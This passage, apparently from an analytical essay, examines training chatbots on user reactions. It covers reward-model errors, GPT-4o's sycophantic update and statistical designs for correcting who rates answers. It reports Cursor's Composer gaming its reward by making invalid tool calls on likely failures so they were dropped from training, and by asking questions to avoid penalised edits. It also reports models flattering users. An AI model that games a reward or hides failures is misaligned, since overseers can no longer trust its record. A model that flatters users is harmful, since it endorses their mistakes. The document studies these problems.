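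Their twelfth version failed in another way. A reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but in the live test people who used it engaged 2.9% less. The reward model's prediction was wrong here, whereas in Han and colleagues' study the predicted reactions did occur and the doubt is about what they meant. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. This limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors, but it wouldn't reveal a reward model that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

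The software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a live test the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit reflects what people wanted more closely than a heart reaction does, because keeping code has consequences for the programmer. The number of dissatisfied messages could fall because fewer users were dissatisfied or because fewer dissatisfied users complained.

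Training on negative signals also rewards a model for keeping failures out of the record. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In our notation, the recorded d fell because e₋ fell, with no change in approval. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

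Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done notice when the model fails them. This is a good argument for broken tool calls, but a weaker one for a chatbot that earns heart reactions with a warm goodbye, which nobody would report as a fault. Frequent retraining keeps the reward tied to reactions to the current model, but it could also make any estimate of e₊ out of date within hours.

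### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and changes to ChatGPT's memory and training data may also have contributed.

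OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Employees who investigated afterwards concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

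The live test was a poor check on the training because it used some of the same evidence. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to attract thumbs-up would do well on part of the test for that reason alone.

It isn't clear whether the thumbs ratings overstated how many people approved. Once everyone had the update, many users complained loudly. Users who enjoyed the flattery may have been more likely to press thumbs-up than those it annoyed were to press thumbs-down. Or most users may have liked the answers, and the complaints came from a vocal minority. OpenAI's account gives no approval rate for users who left no feedback, so it can't settle the question, though the higher rate at which users returned slightly favors the second explanation.

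Some people's liking for GPT-4o was certainly real. Attached users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). But they had kept using other versions of GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, and only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, so their protests are weak evidence about the average user.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. By August 2025, according to *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it watches whether people return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the sycophantic update had done well on daily return, so that measure wouldn't have stopped it.

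### When people approve of bad advice

If an operator could measure approval perfectly, training a chatbot on that measure would no longer reward it for provoking reactions. It would still reward answers that people like but that are bad for them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. The researchers asked participants for their opinions, so the results don't depend on who chose to react. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or didn't. Those it endorsed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to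 the chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, not what later happened to the relationships. Some of the 800 participants may also have been in the right, in which case apologizing wasn't necessarily in their interest. The other two experiments partly address this second problem. Participants imagined themselves in disputes from an online forum, in the place of someone the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. Sycophantic answers reduced their willingness to make amends even more, by 21% and 28%.

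A reward model that predicted these participants' approval exactly would have scored the sycophantic chatbot higher. Correcting for users who didn't react would not change that, and could widen the gap if satisfied users had reacted less often.

*Who's in Charge?* found that conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or making value-laden decisions for them had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. Users may have approved of these conversations more often, those who approved may have been unusually likely to react, or both. Differences in who reacts are probably not the whole explanation, because a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier response in a separate test without user reactions.

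The share of thumbs-up ratings was much lower when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed untrue to their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Such regret was partly what was used to identify these cases, so the low ratings are no surprise. But these people presumably liked the drafts enough to send them, so they could truthfully have given a thumbs-up before sending and a thumbs-down an hour later.

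## How could a feedback pipeline be built to meet the assumptions?

Operators decide when to ask for a rating, where to put the buttons and whom to survey, so they can make some of the assumptions true by design.

### What products record now

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 250,000 queries that users sent in 2025 to Asta, a pair of AI tools for finding and summarizing scientific papers. The logs record when a user follows a link to a paper, opens a section of a report, checks the evidence behind a citation or presses a thumbs button. Fewer than 2% of reports got a thumbs rating, and link clicks predicted better than these ratings whether users would return.

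Follow-up messages are more common than ratings. Google's developers rated only 0.6% of turns, or 2% of conversations, but Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns. Its labels matched human readers' labels 75% of the time. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, perhaps because developers have to write back to get a bad answer fixed but can use a good one without replying. A third of the conversations had only one message from the developer, so they had no follow-up to analyze.

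*Feedback by Design* (2026) studies why chatbot users rarely give detailed feedback and how a better interface could help them give it. More detail would be useful for training, but it wouldn't make the people who give feedback more representative.

### Making the reaction part of the task

A programmer who likes a suggested line of code has to accept it or type it out by hand. Most programmers who approve of a suggestion therefore have a good reason to accept it, so e₊ is probably close to 1. Suppose programmers accept 30% of suggestions. If they accept at least 90% of the suggestions they approve of and none of the others, they approve of between 30% and 33% of all suggestions.

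People sometimes accept code and then delete it, so it helps to check what they keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted characters that stayed in the code by 20%. In live tests of another feature, GitHub tracks how often programmers hide a suggestion, as a negative signal. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor also measure whether edits stay in the code.

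Nam and colleagues point out that acceptance rates don't work for chat, where users can benefit from an answer without accepting anything. A chatbot could hide most of each answer behind a button, as Asta does with the sections of its reports. But pressing the button would show only that the reader wanted to see more, and every reader would have to make an extra click.

### Asking at random times

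If the software chooses at random when to ask for a rating, the people it asks are as likely to approve as everyone else. Kapa, whose assistant answers questions on other companies' websites, does this. According to Kapa's *User satisfaction*, each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey, and the user then gets no more surveys for 30 days.

The pause limits annoyance, which matters because Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. But the pause also makes questions from heavy users less likely to trigger a survey. Someone who asks a question every few months gets a survey for one question in 25. Someone who asks 20 questions a day gets a survey after about 25 questions and then none for the next 600, or about one survey per 625 questions. Kapa could correct for this by calculating each question's chance of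 selection from the user's history and giving more weight to questions with a low chance.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also shows a survey at random, asking "How is Claude doing this session?" According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, users can set the probability of seeing it or turn it off. The survey records when someone presses "Dismiss", which helps separate people who saw the question and declined to answer from people who never noticed it. These two groups differed in opposite ways in the Norwegian employment survey.

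The survey stores the rating without the conversation. This protects privacy, but Anthropic can't tell from the ratings alone which answers people liked. A second prompt may ask permission to upload the transcript, but the people who agree are a selected group, even if the people who gave ratings were not.

Airbnb and Norway's statistics agency have published results from randomized requests. Kapa's and Anthropic's documentation gives no response rates and doesn't compare users who saw a survey with users who didn't.

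People may ignore a survey even when it appears at random times. If 20% of those who see it reply, the range of possible approval rates is still 80 percentage points wide. To narrow the range, the operator could use the survey request as an instrument, but would then have to assume how the request changes each group's propensity to react. A survey that appears only after a user's second question also misses people who leave after one answer.

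### Varying the buttons and the interface

An operator could give a random half of users larger thumbs buttons. Both halves would be equally likely to approve, as long as the buttons didn't change how people read the answers.

The design is easy to build but needs a lot of traffic. Suppose 0.2% of answers get thumbs-up and 0.4% get thumbs-down, and larger buttons raise each rate by 0.1 percentage points. Even if the operator knew that the larger buttons had raised both propensities by the same number of percentage points, estimating approval with a standard error of five percentage points would take about 350,000 answers in each half.

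Changing the layout can also change what people read. When Chang and colleagues showed two answers side by side, readers focused on the end of the first line and the lines just below it in the left-hand answer, and on the opening words of the right-hand one. A large button might draw attention away from the text. The operator could show the buttons only after someone scrolls to the end, but would then get no ratings from people who stopped reading early.

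An operator can link the logs from several interfaces by showing the same answer in each, in the same way that randomly swapping positions links logs for search results. This works if the operator assigns the interfaces at random and the interfaces don't affect approval. People choose whether to use a phone or a computer, so the operator can randomize only between layouts on the same device.

To apply the measured change in reaction rates to other answers, the operator must assume that a new layout multiplies every answer's propensity by the same factor. Suppose that switching from the standard layout to a compact one reduces the share of readers who copy an explanation from 6% to 3%, and the share who copy a code sample from 8% to 2%. The first rate falls by half and the second by three quarters, so the assumption is false. Even if both had fallen by half, it could still be false for other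 answers.

The chatbot would also have to reuse answers, which works only for common questions. A stored answer may suit a particular user less well than a new one.

### Asking the same person again

Some users rate answers far more often than others. An operator can keep this from distorting a comparison between two kinds of answer, such as travel tips and poems, by comparing ratings from the same users. But each user may still react more readily to one kind than the other. At one rating per 50 answers, it would also take a long time to collect enough ratings from most users.

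Asking again about the same answer can reveal more, even if the second request goes only to people who ignored the first. Suppose an operator asks 1,000 randomly chosen users and gets these replies:

| | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the first request | 150 | 160 |
| Reply to the second request | 50 | 48 |

The other 592 never reply. Of those who reply, 49% approve. Survey researchers sometimes assume that people who never reply resemble those who reply late. Under that assumption, approval would be about 50%.

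*A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (2021) assumes instead that people's opinions have the same effect on whether they reply to the first request as to the second. We can measure that effect by dividing disapprovers' odds of replying by approvers' odds. In the example, that ratio is the same for both requests only if 400 of the 592 silent users approve. That makes 600 approvers and 400 disapprovers, so approval is 60%. Of the approvers, 25% replied to the first request, and 11% of the rest replied to the second. The figures for disapprovers are 40% and 20%, so their odds of replying were twice the approvers' odds both times.

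This method doesn't require silent people to resemble anyone who replied. But it fails if a second request works differently from the first, for instance because annoyed users block further messages. Two requests aren't enough to detect this failure, though a third would provide a partial check.

### Following up silent users

The most direct solution is to ask a random sample of the people who didn't react and keep asking until they reply. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, trace this idea to a 1946 paper by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who proposed mailing out questionnaires, waiting, and then sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who hadn't answered. If everyone in that sample responds, combining the two sets of answers in the right proportions gives an unbiased estimate.

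Suppose 5% of readers press thumbs-up and 10% press thumbs-down, and that 60% of a random sample of the silent 85% say they approve. Then, apart from sampling error,

a = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.56

The method requires no assumption about why people did not react. But it combines survey responses with behavioral data, so it does not recover approval from behavioral data alone. For a chatbot whose users rate 0.6% of answers, nearly all of the information would come from the survey.

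Neusy and colleagues consider it unrealistic today to expect everyone to respond. If half of the follow-up sample replies, and 60% of those who reply approve, then 30% of the sample definitely approves and another 50% might. Approval is therefore between 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.305 and 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.73. In general, the width of the range is the share of silent users multiplied by the share of the follow-up sample that doesn't reply.

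An operator with a fixed budget should therefore choose a small sample and follow up persistently. In the example, 180 replies would leave a range 8.5 points wide from a sample of 200, but 68 points wide from a sample of 900. Neusy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in simulations based on real business surveys. Error was close to its lowest with the largest sample for which the budget covered calling each business until it answered or refused. They also note that late replies cause problems if the follow-up sample has already been drawn, so a chatbot operator should decide in advance how long to wait for a reaction.

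Statistical agencies still use the design. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case bounds to the people who don't answer the follow-up, as in the calculation above. The researchers tested the method in a survey experiment in which 536 of 1,980 participants hadn't answered. Alexander Coppock reports that following up 100 of them narrowed the range for the effect from 3.25 points to 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 6. That implies roughly 70 of the 100 replied.

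Coppock and colleagues also offer a compromise for when the range is too wide. The analyst assumes that most of the remaining nonrespondents resemble the people who answered the follow-up, but that a fraction δ could all approve or all disapprove. In the chatbot example, if half of the sample replied, δ = 0.2 would give a range of 51% to 59%. Like κ, δ has to come from outside the data.

Their method assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given at first. They warn that payment, a delay or a different way of asking could break this assumption. Delay is a particular problem for chatbots, because a user who was happy with some code on Monday may find a bug in it by Friday. The operator can check for such changes by sending the same survey to some of the people who pressed a button. If these people contradict their earlier ratings, silent users' answers may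 have changed too.

The survey should also be short. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, compared 129 people who finished it with 108 who completed only part. Of those who finished, 81.4% used chatbots daily, versus 28.7% of the others. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly, but only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated it, so the comparison could have missed a sizable difference.

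Using an AI judge in place of the silent users would save money, but its ratings might not reflect what those users approve of. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four language models, giving them six examples and the same context that users of a personalized research tool had. The models were no more accurate at predicting which outputs users liked than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

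With approval at 56%, approvers have a 9% chance of reacting and disapprovers a 23% chance. The operator can use these propensities to track approval until something changes how people react. The follow-up also provides the silent users' verdicts, which are needed to test whether a shadow variable, such as a hidden check of whether code runs, satisfies exclusion.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking a correction against a small "anchor set" of interactions that people have judged. With 100 verdicts, the check would be accurate only to within about 10 points. The verdicts must also come from the users themselves, since hired judges may want different things.

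### Compulsory choices and voluntary votes

Developers often pay people to compare two answers. If these workers have to choose before they can continue, every comparison gets a response, so approval doesn't have to be separated from the propensity to react. But the workers are different people from the users, and they read the answers for different reasons.

Chang and colleagues' study shows some of the difficulties of requiring workers to judge every answer. 27 of the 83 workers completed 80% of the 1,336 tasks. Some workers barely read the answers, and the researchers removed 24 whose summaries of the conversations were weak. Workers also bear none of the consequences of choosing a wrong answer.

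When workers must choose an answer, some who would otherwise not have responded may click at random. Suppose workers choose answer A over answer B 71% of the time. On test questions where one answer is plainly worse, they choose the worse one 15% of the time. Since a random click would land on it half the time, this suggests that about 30% of choices are random. Excluding those, workers choose A (0.71 − 0.15)/0.70 = 80% of the time. This correction assumes that workers are equally careless on test questions and ordinary ones.

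Forced choices also hide ties. Suppose 36% of people prefer A, 24% prefer B and 40% have no preference. If those with no preference choose at random, A wins 56% of the comparisons, compared with 60% among people who have a preference. If they all pick the longer answer, and B is longer, B wins 64%. A "tie" button would record their indifference. A "skip" button could bring back the original problem, because people who prefer A may skip more or less often than people who prefer B.

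On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and can vote for one. Hiding the models' names keeps people from voting for a favorite company, but visitors still decide whether to vote. Suppose 60% of visitors prefer a careful answer and 5% of them vote, while 40% prefer a cheerful one and 10% of them vote. The careful answer gets about 43% of the votes.

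The visitors' questions may be unusual too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people come to evaluate models, with those in WildChat, a collection from people who shared their logs in exchange for free use of a chatbot. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly defined tasks, while the WildChat conversations are closer to what users actually need.

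An operator could combine the advantages of both by showing a random sample of ordinary users two answers to their own question and requiring a choice. These users would care about the result, but the interruption might make some leave or choose carelessly. A comparison also can't show whether people approve of either answer, so the operator would still need to ask about that separately.

### Which assumptions can a design secure?

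In the table, "survey" means a follow-up of randomly chosen users, including silent ones, that nearly everyone answers.

| Assumption | Design that would secure it | Can the operator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone who approves reacts | Make reacting necessary to use the answer | Yes, with a survey |
| A request or a larger button doesn't change approval | Random assignment, with the request after the reader has finished | Yes, by surveying both groups |
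| A request adds equal points to both propensities | None | Partly, with a third group that gets a stronger request; fully, with a survey |
| A new layout multiplies every answer's propensity by the same factor | None; showing the same answers in randomly assigned layouts measures the factor | Partly, by comparing the change across answers |
| People react equally readily to every kind of answer they approve of | None; repeated ratings remove only differences between users | Yes, with a survey for each kind of answer |
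| Opinions affect replies to the first and second requests equally | Identical requests, close together | Partly, with a third request |
| A hidden test result has no direct link to reacting | Keep the result from users, though this may not be enough | Yes, with a survey |
| People give the same verdict in a follow-up as they would have given at first | Same wording, short delay, no payment | Partly, by asking people who have already reacted |
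| People who ignore the follow-up resemble those who answer it | None; persistent follow-up makes the assumption matter less | No, but worst-case bounds show how much it matters |
| Propensities stay the same after a model update | None | Yes, by repeating the survey |
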